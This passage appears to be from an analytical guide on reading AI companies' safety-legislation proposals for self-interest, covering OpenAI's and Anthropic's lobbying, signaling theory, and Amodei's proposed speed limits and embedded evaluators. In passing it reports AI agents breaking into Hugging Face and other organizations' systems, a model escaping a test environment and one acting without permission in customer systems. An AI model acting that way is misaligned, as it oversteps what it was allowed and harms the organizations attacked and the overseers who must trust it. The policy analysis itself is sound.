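OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported three state safety laws by 2026. Critics tend to call such a change opportunism, while the company attributes its more recent shifts to what new models can do. The company may also have held the same views throughout and been responding to different bills.

Comparing the texts is the easiest way to check whether a company changed its position because the bill was different. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information, while SB 1047 would have made them take precautions against catastrophe and face lawsuits if they failed. A company could consistently oppose SB 1047 and accept SB 53. But SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 315 both include outside audits, so unless OpenAI objected only to other parts of SB 1047, it changed its mind about a state requiring them.

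New evidence should come before the change of position and be relevant to the particular rule. OpenAI's dates fit fairly well. Lehane's warning against technical reviews by states appeared on July 15. Days later, the company traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and in September he endorsed SB 813. A model escape from a test environment is a good reason to want more outside testing, but a much weaker reason to support SB 1119, which concerns children and chatbots.

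The break-in also gave OpenAI a strong political reason to change. It brought bad publicity and more scrutiny from regulators, so the dates would look much the same if the company had acted only to protect its reputation. When one event supplies both the evidence and the pressure, a reader has to look for behavior that the pressure alone wouldn't explain. A company is more convincing if it said in advance which discovery would change its mind, or if it supports a strict rule after the public has lost interest or before anyone can tell whether the bill will pass. OpenAI's support for SB 53 and the four California bills came too late to meet that last condition. Its support for the audits in the FRONTIER Act is more convincing on that count, because that bill had not passed either chamber.

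Anthropic's changes need the same treatment. It had called its 2025 transparency plan an interim step, so its move to blocking powers in 2026 was unsurprising, and its models' growing abilities are a plausible reason for it. But the government order that took two of its own models offline in June may also help explain its reported objection to the Senate bill. The company may have learned from the order how officials could misuse such a power, or it may have disliked the power only after officials used it on Anthropic. Its objections to SB 1047 in 2024 suggest a simpler explanation, that it had never been comfortable with officials acting alone before any harm occurred.

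The next Congress should make both records easier to interpret. With Democrats in the majority, OpenAI may have to decide whether to support mandatory audits and federal testing in a bill that leaves state laws in place. Supporting it would make the company's explanation about capabilities much more credible, while losing interest would mean that it probably wanted preemption most. A bill that lets the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model immediately and gives the developer a hearing within days would test Anthropic. It would address the company's reasonable fear of arbitrary government action, leaving little reason to object except that the power might be used.

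## Step five: decide how far to discount the plan

After checking a plan's scope, audits and terms against the company's lobbying, a reader may still not know the company's motives. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records both fit more than one explanation. That uncertainty matters mainly for claims that readers must take on trust, so they should discount a claim more the harder it is for an outsider to check.

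| Statement | Can an outsider check it? | Discount for the author's interest |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 spares developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties | Yes, in the text of the law | None |
| Auditors whom a company picks and pays will be lenient | Partly, from studies such as the one in Gujarat | Small |
| Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a model uses | Only with the company's records | Moderate |
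| An unreleased model can't do serious harm | Only with access to the model | Large |

### Two opposite mistakes

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. "Anthropic wrote the bill, so the bill protects Anthropic" is an example. The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow, because a company and the public sometimes want the same rule.

The opposite mistake is to treat developers' plans as neutral technical advice because developers know more about their models than anyone else. A surgeon who recommends an operation also knows more than the patient, but she earns a fee if the patient agrees. Her opinion is worth having, and the patient still has reason to get a second one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a campaign group's blueprint for a federal law, applies the same distinction to safety standards,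 saying that developers should have real input but that "input is different from authorship."

### What an interested expert can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an expert who knows the facts and advises a decision-maker who can't check what she says. Because the two want somewhat different actions, the expert ends up reporting only a range that contains the truth. She can convey more when their interests are closer.

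Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. An official wants safeguards exactly as strict as the danger requires, and the developer always wants them ten points lighter. If the official believed the exact scores the developer reported, a developer with a model at 60 would report 50. The official would learn to add ten, the developer would subtract another ten, and the official would soon learn nothing from the scores.

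The developer can still credibly send a rougher message, but at most it can convey whether the danger is above or below 70. The official responds to "below" with safeguards at 35 and to "above" with safeguards at 85, the middle of each range. A developer with a model at 80 would like safeguards at 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted safeguards only five points below the danger level, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted them 25 points below, it could not credibly convey anything.

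The size of the discount should depend on the subject as well as the company. No developer wants its model to help start a pandemic, so a detailed account of how to test for that danger deserves a fair amount of trust. A developer's interests differ much more from the public's over whether a finished model should wait three months for further tests.

Some statements are uninformative because every developer would make them. The review *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the example of job applicants, who would all claim to be highly skilled if they could raise their pay just by saying so. A careless developer would want a reputation for care as much as a careful one would, so a promise to put safety first shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the developer.

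Comparisons can be more credible than absolute claims. Sobel describes a model in which an expert can honestly rank two quantities even though she couldn't credibly state the size of either. A developer that wants every danger to look small may still be truthful about which one worries it most. But the ranking is suspect if the developer sells a remedy for one of the dangers, such as software for defending against cyberattacks.

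The first rule is to give more weight to statements against interest, which would hurt their author if people believed or acted on them. The harm has to be greater for an author with bad motives than for one with good motives, because otherwise both would make the statement. Anthropic's lobbying against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws passes this test fairly well. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would have lost more by defeating the moratorium than one that wanted the rules.

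When an AI company says its technology is dangerous, it also tells investors and customers that its models are powerful. The statement is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be from most manufacturers, who would hate to say it about their products. Clark's speech may have been sincere, but his description of his own company's products as frightening doesn't prove it.

### Reading what a plan leaves out

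An omission is easier to interpret when the author could have given checkable information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller promises "at least six," a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller gives no number, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller does best to state the true number.

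In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman and suggests that the model also applies to a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator. In another version, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Most readers of a long AI plan are in this buyer's position, especially if they read only the company's summary.

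The theory assumes that the author has the information, that disclosure has almost no downside, and that readers can tell when something is missing. Policy plans often don't meet these conditions. A company may leave out a number because it doesn't have one, or keep a test method secret because publishing it would help an attacker. Strong performers sometimes withhold information too. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings.

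Readers are more likely to discount a plan too little than too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders could reveal a fact to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

The second practical rule is to ask what a disinterested author would have included. An omission counts most when the author clearly knew about the missing item. For example, Anthropic's October draft left out safeguards against evaluator shopping that the company had proposed in June. Anthropic clearly knew about these safeguards, though it may have left them out because the draft was unfinished.

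Grossman also argues that when buyers can't verify a product's quality even after the sale, the seller can offer a warranty against something visible, such as a breakdown. A partial warranty makes buyers suspicious, because the seller of a sound product could have afforded a full one. Liability for accidents works somewhat like a warranty on an AI model, so a company that calls its model safe while asking for legal immunity invites the same suspicion. The comparison is imperfect because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas harm from an AI model also depends on what its users do.

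### Putting numbers on a suspicion

Some readers will still want to estimate a company's motive, if only to decide how far to trust the claims they can't check. Expressing that estimate as probabilities makes the guesswork visible. Suppose a reader starts by thinking it equally likely that a plan's author mainly wanted to protect the company or mainly wanted to protect the public. All the numbers here are invented.

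| Clue in the plan | Chance of the clue if mainly self-protective | Chance of the clue if mainly protective of the public | Chance that the plan is mainly self-protective, after this clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| It exempts small firms | 0.7 | 0.9 | 44% |
| It preempts state law broadly and has a weak trigger for stopping a model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 70% |

To update the odds, the reader multiplies them by the ratio of the two chances for each clue:

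1 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 2.33

Odds of 2.33 to 1 equal a probability of 70%. The exemption barely changes the estimate because both kinds of author would usually include one. The second clue changes it a lot because the reader thinks self-protective authors are three times as likely to write such terms.

That guess is open to challenge. The Washington Examiner notes that many in the industry have favored preemption, which supports a fairly high number for self-protective authors. But an author who cared only about the public might also accept preemption if Cimino is right that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law without it.

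| Change to the example | Chance that the plan is mainly self-protective |
|---|---|
| No change | 70% |
| Public-minded authors accept the preemption terms half the time (0.5 instead of 0.2) | 48% |
| The reader starts at three to one in favor of the company | 44% |
| Self-protective authors who want broad preemption nearly always exempt small firms too (0.95 instead of 0.7) | 76% |
| The reader counts preemption and the weak trigger as separate clues, each 0.6 against 0.2 | 88% |

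The last two rows show how treating clues as independent can mislead a reader. A company might propose exempting small firms to make broad preemption easier to pass, in which case the exemption is no longer reassuring. Preemption and a weak trigger may also come from a single bargain with legislators. If so, counting them separately raises the estimate to 88% even though the second clue adds no information.

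A reader can therefore get almost any answer from reasonable-looking guesses, but the exercise still helps show which guess a disagreement depends on. If one person gives the preemption clue a probability of 0.2 assuming the authors are public-minded, and another gives it 0.5, they can argue about what Congress would pass instead of about Amodei's character.

### Comparing the plan with an outside baseline

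A reader can avoid guessing at motives by comparing the company's plan with one from people who don't sell AI and examining only the differences. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, has published six minimum conditions for a federal law, and then a detailed blueprint.

ARI isn't neutral, even though it doesn't sell AI models. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman who said preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake," as ArcaMax reported. He also helped found Public First, the election network with financial ties to Amodei and Anthropic. According to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026), ARI is building an operation to advise state lawmakers, which would have less to do if Congress preempted state laws. ARI's blueprint credits the people who worked on it but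 doesn't name the group's funders. Policy papers often omit donors, but a reader who applies the rule about silence to companies should ask ARI for its donor list too.

The table compares Americans for Responsible Innovation's conditions with OpenAI's June blueprint and with Anthropic's October draft as journalists and lawyers have described it.

| ARI's minimum condition | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
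|---|---|---|
| Developers don't set safety standards alone | CAISI writes the methods for technical assessments; no named author for the yearly audit's standards | The Commerce Department may never set standards for evaluators |
| Standards are mandatory, and government enforces them | Binding duties, but CAISI can only recommend changes to a model | Binding duties, with some penalties still blank |
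| Models must pass an evaluation before release | CAISI evaluates them, but can't stop a release | Outside evaluators assess developers and models every 180 days |
| A clear procedure exists for restricting or pausing a model | No power to block a release | A judge can order it if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Independent checks, by government at first | Developers retain their compliance auditors; CAISI certifies technical assessors | Developers may pay evaluators, who certify themselves |
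| Narrow preemption, and only under a strong federal law | States stop regulating the same risks | States lose three subjects; Anthropic has promised to revise this |

The comparison removes some suspicions. ARI would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI has no models to sell, yet it too wants to bind only a handful of companies, so a similar limit in a company's plan is little evidence of the company's motive. ARI's test has no revenue requirement, so it would probably cover the open-weight laboratory from the earlier example, which spent heavily but earned little. Anthropic's June test covered that laboratory too, and this overlap makes it less likely that Anthropic chose its test to burden a rival that gives models away.

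Other differences remain. Under ARI's blueprint, senior officials could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force until the court decided, up to a fixed limit. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's approval first, but ARI's version would address much of the company's fear of arbitrary orders. The government restricted Anthropic's models on June 12, and under ARI's rule it would have had to ask a court for an extension by June 15. Anthropic therefore needs another reason to make the public wait for a judge's approval before a model is halted.

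ARI would have government examiners do all the audits until there are enough qualified private verifiers. Developers would then pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer. Even in the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. It is therefore more worrying if a plan leaves out the government-assigned verifier than if it lets a developer choose one.

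Where a company's plan agrees with the baseline, a reader should check whether the agreement is independent. ARI's conditions on preemption and liability match those in Anthropic's June framework almost point for point, and the framework came first. ARI may have borrowed them, or both may have drawn on the same source. Either way, ARI's agreement is weaker evidence for those conditions than an independent opinion would be.

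The baseline can also be wrong, so it helps to check a second outside opinion. ARI admits that the government probably couldn't continuously examine every developer as their number grew, and a company might have good reasons to prefer private evaluators from the start. LawAI recommended against passing the June draft of the Great American AI Act, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Since two outside groups want both changes, a company that wants the reverse should have to explain why.

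### Critics have interests too

Most of the people who attack the companies' plans would also gain or lose by them.

| Critic | Possible gain | What to discount | What to check anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors in startups | Light rules make their companies cheaper to run | Forecasts that a law will ruin startups | Which startups the law binds |
| Open-weight developers | They keep customers whom stricter rules might drive away | Assurances that published models add no danger | Whether a developer that can't see its users could obey the rule |
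| Chip makers | More training means more sales | Forecasts of national decline if training slows | Whether the plan limits training at all |
| Compliance vendors | Mandatory audits bring them customers | Claims that nobody can be safe without their services | Whether repeat tests confirm the auditors' findings |
| Campaign groups | Public alarm can bring donations and influence | Predictions of disaster, from AI or from regulation | Their reading of the bill's text |

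Campaign groups exist on both sides. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group, published a coalition letter urging Congress to preempt state AI laws temporarily. The letter argues that a time limit would keep Congress from locking in a permanent outcome before people understand the technology. A reader can check that argument by looking for an end date in the bill, without knowing who funds the group. The June discussion draft included an end date after three years.

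Critics can also make statements against their own interest. Darren Kimura's warning that OpenAI's request to California could create a moat went against his interest in selling AI controls, so it deserves more weight than the same warning from a startup investor.

Letting the two sides argue won't always bring out the facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied parties that can offer verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between the parties, while for others competition isn't always enough. It works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

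The debate over audits may not always meet that condition. Large developers can advertise a good result, evaluators earn fees, and safety groups get a reform they campaigned for, so none of them would be eager to publicize it if the audits found very little. Investors and open-weight developers would have more reason to, and a reader who dismissed them as self-interested could miss the most important fact about the policy. An objection is especially credible when critics with opposing goals both make it.

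### A checklist for any plan

The questions below apply equally to plans from a company and from its critics. One bad answer about who can stop a dangerous model may matter more than several good ones, so the answers don't add up to a score.

| Question | Worrying answer | Reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Mainly the author's rivals, or everyone equally whatever their size | Developers of dangerous models, including the author |
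| Who can change the thresholds? | Nobody, or officials who can only raise them | Officials who can move them either way on published evidence |
| What do outsiders examine? | Only whether the company kept its own promises | The promises, the models and the safeguards |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company | A regulator or a lottery chooses; a common fund pays |
| What does the public see? | That an audit took place | The findings, with reasons for anything removed |
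| When do state laws give way? | At once, even to weaker federal rules | Only once federal rules at least as strict are working |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | Nobody, or a court after proof that is hard to get in time | An official immediately, with a court review soon afterward |
| Does compliance block lawsuits? | Yes, even for careless developers | No |
| Which clauses are precise? | Those that benefit the author | The duties as well as the benefits |
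| What did the author do when a real bill was close? | Opposed it, then praised it after it became law | Supported it before the vote, at some cost |
| Which claims rest on the author's word? | The main ones | Minor ones, with access for outsiders to check them |
| What would a disinterested author have added? | Safeguards the author has proposed elsewhere | Nothing important |
| Who objects to it? | Critics with opposite interests, for the same reason | Only those who would lose money, with forecasts nobody can check |

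## A full worked reading: the proposals to slow frontier development

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry, including his own company, to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, though he didn't want to halt training.

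His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

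On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes them in detail:

1. Risk assessment: developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
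3. Embedded evaluators: all frontier companies would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit: a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing: an agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. It could block a model that passed a threshold without the safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent.

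### Who agreed and who refused

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also promised to admit evaluators. Alberto adds in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Lehane had called three days earlier for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, so Altman's answer wasn't a sudden change of position.

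Each of them had something to gain. OpenAI shared the lead with Anthropic and would keep its position if everyone slowed equally. It had also just caused the worst incident of the summer, and Amodei was telling the public not to treat the incident as one company's failure. Alberto doubts that the other laboratories can catch the two leaders, so xAI and Google might benefit from a rule that held the leaders back. Agreeing in September required little of any of them, since nobody had to slow down yet. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

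Zuckerberg had less reason to like the plan, since the blocking powers Amodei proposed need the kind of national regulator that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against. Meta would also find it harder to catch up if a speed limit applied equally to every company.

Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins." He doesn't sell AI models, but a president can take credit for a boom and would take the blame if China overtook the United States. Chinese state media called the essay a "Cold War playbook." Chinese AI labs would gain from an American slowdown, but Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from them.

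The mood had cooled by the time Amodei turned his call into principles for a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Whom the rules would bind

Amodei says that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately" to frontier companies. Hot Air objects that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1% of the roughly 10²⁷ used for today's leading models. The writer suspects that the bill would also apply to much smaller developers.

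Hot Air's objection is right about computing, but it may be wrong about which companies the rules would cover. Quartz reported that Anthropic's June framework paired the same compute threshold with a test of AI revenue or research spending. Under that framework, a startup with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending would be exempt however much computing it used. If the final bill leaves out the revenue and spending test, Hot Air's criticism will be correct and Amodei's assurance will mean very little.

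The two essays also extend the rules to models that are never sold. The rules would therefore cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, and a company couldn't escape them by keeping its best model for its own researchers.

### Who gains from a speed limit

Critics say that a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead in the market. That depends on how the law defines the models it delays.

A waiting period doesn't stop research, because the developer can carry on with its older models. Suppose the next model needs 240 days of work with the old model's help, and the new model doubles the pace. A developer that uses the new model at once finishes in 120 days. If it has to wait 60 days, it does 60 days' worth of work at the old pace and the other 180 at double speed, which takes 90 more days. It finishes after 150 days, so the 60-day wait costs it only 30. In general,

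delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

where W is the length of the wait and s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model is no help, s is 1 and the wait costs nothing. If it makes research ten times faster, a 60-day wait costs 54 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when self-improvement is strongest, as a safety rule should.

Doubling the pace is probably an overestimate for a single generation of models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. That figure appears to compare progress with AI help to progress without it, and the gain from one model to the next would be smaller.

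If the leader finishes its current model on day 0, a rival that is 90 days behind reaches the same level on day 90.

| Rule | Leader's next model | Rival's next model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed limit | Day 120 | Day 210 | 90 days |
| Everyone stops all work for the same 60 days | Day 180 | Day 270 | 90 days |
| Each company waits 60 days after each new model of its own | Day 150 | Day 240 | 90 days |
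| Only a model better than every other company's has to wait | Day 150 | Day 210 | 60 days |

The leader keeps its place if everyone stops together, or if each company must wait whenever it beats its own previous model. But if only a model that beats the whole industry has to wait, the rival gains 30 days with each generation and catches up after three. The phrase "significantly more capable" could support either rule, so a bill would have to specify what the new model must be more capable than, and which American companies gain would depend on that choice.

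Anthropic's voluntary version looks more like the rule that hurts a leader. According to Freedom Bunker, the company waits 14 days before using a new model in research on future models if the new model "advances the frontier." If "the frontier" means the industry's frontier, Anthropic waits only when it is ahead.

Hot Air quotes two jokes about the essay. In one, Amodei wants to slow his competitors so that Anthropic stays ahead. In the other, he wants them to wait until Anthropic catches up. Each would fairly describe some speed limit, but they can't both describe the same one.

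The pacing principle could also change which developers are ahead. The leader would reach a capability threshold first and, unless it had the required safeguards ready, might have to stop there while its rivals closed the gap. Anthropic has spent heavily on safeguards, so it could gain from this rule, as the London weavers gained from a cloth standard they already met.

A slower race would save all the leading companies money. Suppose each generation of models costs $2 billion to train. A company that trains a new generation every 120 days spends about $6.1 billion a year, and one that does so every 150 days spends about $4.9 billion. Amodei is fairly open about the commercial side. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

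The savings would be worth less if customers left for Chinese models, which an American law wouldn't slow. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. In the example above, a Chinese laboratory six months behind would also gain 30 days per generation. Hot Air argues that the lead is already small, since one Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. It adds that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper. A single index is weak evidence, but customers who care mainly about price may not need the best model.

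### Evaluators inside the companies

A speed limit would be almost impossible to enforce without someone independent on site, because a company can use a model in its own research without leaving any public trace. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights a more general reason Amodei gave for having someone there. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

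Hot Air argues that the outside evaluators would be too close to Anthropic because, although legally separate, they belong to the same small movement, with shared funders and long friendships. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator, and METR began assessing Anthropic in October. METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, but such ties could still make it too friendly to the company.

METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research doesn't settle whether METR is independent of Anthropic. A captive evaluator might have avoided such an alarming finding, but it also supports Amodei's case for a speed limit. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own rules would be better evidence of independence.

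The best reply to the critics is in the plan itself, under which evaluators could come directly from the government, as bank supervisors do, or from private organizations that the government licenses. If the law had a public body assign the evaluators, Anthropic's ties to them wouldn't matter much. But the plan only offers these arrangements as possibilities, and a law that let each company pick from a list of licensed evaluators would not solve the problem.

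Zvi Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He welcomes the evaluators but finds that companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also worries that a determined company could game its risk reports. Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its own separate safety policy.

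Hot Air wants less regulation and Mowshowitz wants more, yet both doubt that current evaluators can hold a company accountable. Their shared doubt therefore deserves more weight than either critic's theory about Amodei.

### The terms attached

In the November essay, Amodei asks for little on state law and lawsuits that would help Anthropic. He wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas, with states free to go further, and he says a company that follows the rules should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. The essay also drops the October draft bill's requirement of imminent danger and covers AI that speeds up AI research, which the draft left off its list of risks.

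The blocking power would follow "a defined administrative process," and much would depend on how Congress defined it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. His objection is good, and Anthropic has reason to share it after the government forced its models offline in June. Le Pogam also charged that incumbents would shut out newcomers, but this is a weaker objection for a company like his, which makes video tools and probably wouldn't be covered.

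The terms on China are the most clearly helpful to Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists them: no shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to China, no remote access from China to data centers, better protection of model weights and stricter measures against distillation. These would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. They would also keep an American slowdown from giving China the lead. In the earlier example, they would have to slow a Chinese laboratory by 30 days per generation just to keep the gap unchanged. Anyone who supports the speed limit therefore has a reason to want them, regardless of their effect on Anthropic's sales.

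Coordination between companies is the riskiest term. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds would be "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because of antitrust law. The November version is safer because an agency would set the thresholds for the companies to follow. A bill that let the companies settle the pace among themselves would deserve much more suspicion.

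### What the companies gave up

The record includes several pauses, and some are better evidence than others.

| Action | Cost to the company | Can outsiders verify it? | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January | At least six weeks in a close race | Only if someone independent saw the original schedule | It was running late anyway |
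| Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models | Sales, once a new model is ready | Yes | It had just released two |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models in research | About 7 days per model in the example above | Only from inside | It makes the request for 60 to 90 days look sincere |
| Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators | Exposed secrets and possible bad findings | Partly, through what the evaluators publish | A better reputation |
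| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | Research time | Only from inside | It had to repair its safeguards after Hugging Face |
| OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Sales of a finished model | Yes | Customers might not trust a model that acts without permission |

Anthropic's delay is the largest sacrifice it claims. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. He denied that any security incident had caused the delay and said it would continue if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

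A critic quoted by Hot Air thinks Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't rule this out, because companies don't publish their training schedules, though METR might be able to if it saw Anthropic's plan when it began work in October.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues. Moving senior researchers away from new models is a real sacrifice. But much of the work protects Anthropic's own model weights and trade secrets from theft, and a company that didn't care about the public might do the same.

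The release pause looks less costly given how recently Anthropic had released new models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. A company with two new models on sale can stop releasing for a while without losing many customers. The pause will cost Anthropic more the longer it lasts, especially if Google keeps up its pace.

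OpenAI's decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to verify, because the public can see that the model hasn't been released. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. The decision was probably right for the public, but it is weak evidence of generosity, since a model that exceeded its instructions in a customer's systems could have seriously harmed OpenAI's business.

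#### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in a listing that raised $81 billion. Alberto notes that some readers took the September essay as marketing for the listing. The suspicion is reasonable, because warning that AI is powerful also advertises it. But Amodei was proposing to slow development of the product whose growth investors were about to pay for, and Actualno reports that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests.

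The November essay came 11 days after the listing, too late to raise the price of the shares Anthropic had sold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei's phrase "costly delays," but investors didn't seem worried. The Straits Times reports that the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, at $98.85, above the offer price of $83. One morning's trading in a new and volatile stock proves little, but a sacrifice is weaker evidence of motive if the share price rises in response than if it falls.

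#### The change since October

Anthropic's position on blocking powers changed considerably in the six weeks or so after its October draft. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for an agency that could block even training. The company may have listened to its critics or noticed that Democrats would control Congress from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Democrats could get a bill through Congress, though the White House might be unenthusiastic about it. Anthropic's lobbying in the new Congress will be better evidence than either text.

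### How far to discount the claims

Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development needs only a small discount, because METR examined it from outside. His forecast about the botnet needs a larger one. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) recalls that he was OpenAI's research director in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the warning looks exaggerated. But the botnet forecast starts from incidents that Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026, in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Outsiders can check those incidents, though nobody can check the forecast itself.

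Anthropic benefits at least as much from Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely as from the frightening claims that critics have concentrated on. If he were wrong, the company would have no business. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover his mistake. A reader should discount the claim heavily. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but this promise adds little, since any developer could make it.

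Some proposals from outside the AI companies go further than Amodei's, and others are more hesitant about slowing down. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), safety experts argue that his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar says that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm. If a slowdown becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automated research and then push companies to move resources into safer work.

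Their thresholds resemble Amodei's pacing principle, which makes it less likely that he designed the principle only to suit Anthropic. They also want any measure to avoid putting cautious laboratories at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies. A legal speed limit protects cautious laboratories better than the voluntary pauses, which leave Anthropic waiting while Google releases models. But it could concentrate power if the leading companies helped choose the evaluators or set the thresholds.

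### Verdict

Anthropic would probably gain from a common slowdown. It would spend less on competing with other developers, and the terms on China would hold back some of its cheapest rivals. Its position among American companies would depend on which models the rule delays. If the rule delays only models more capable than anything else in the industry, it puts the leading company at a disadvantage and helps its rivals.

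The evidence about motive modestly favors the view that Amodei means what he says. Anthropic let in outsiders who could embarrass it, and it claims to have given up six weeks while a large competitor kept releasing models. But no independent party has confirmed the original schedule, and the company's support for strong blocking powers is so recent that no vote in Congress has tested it.

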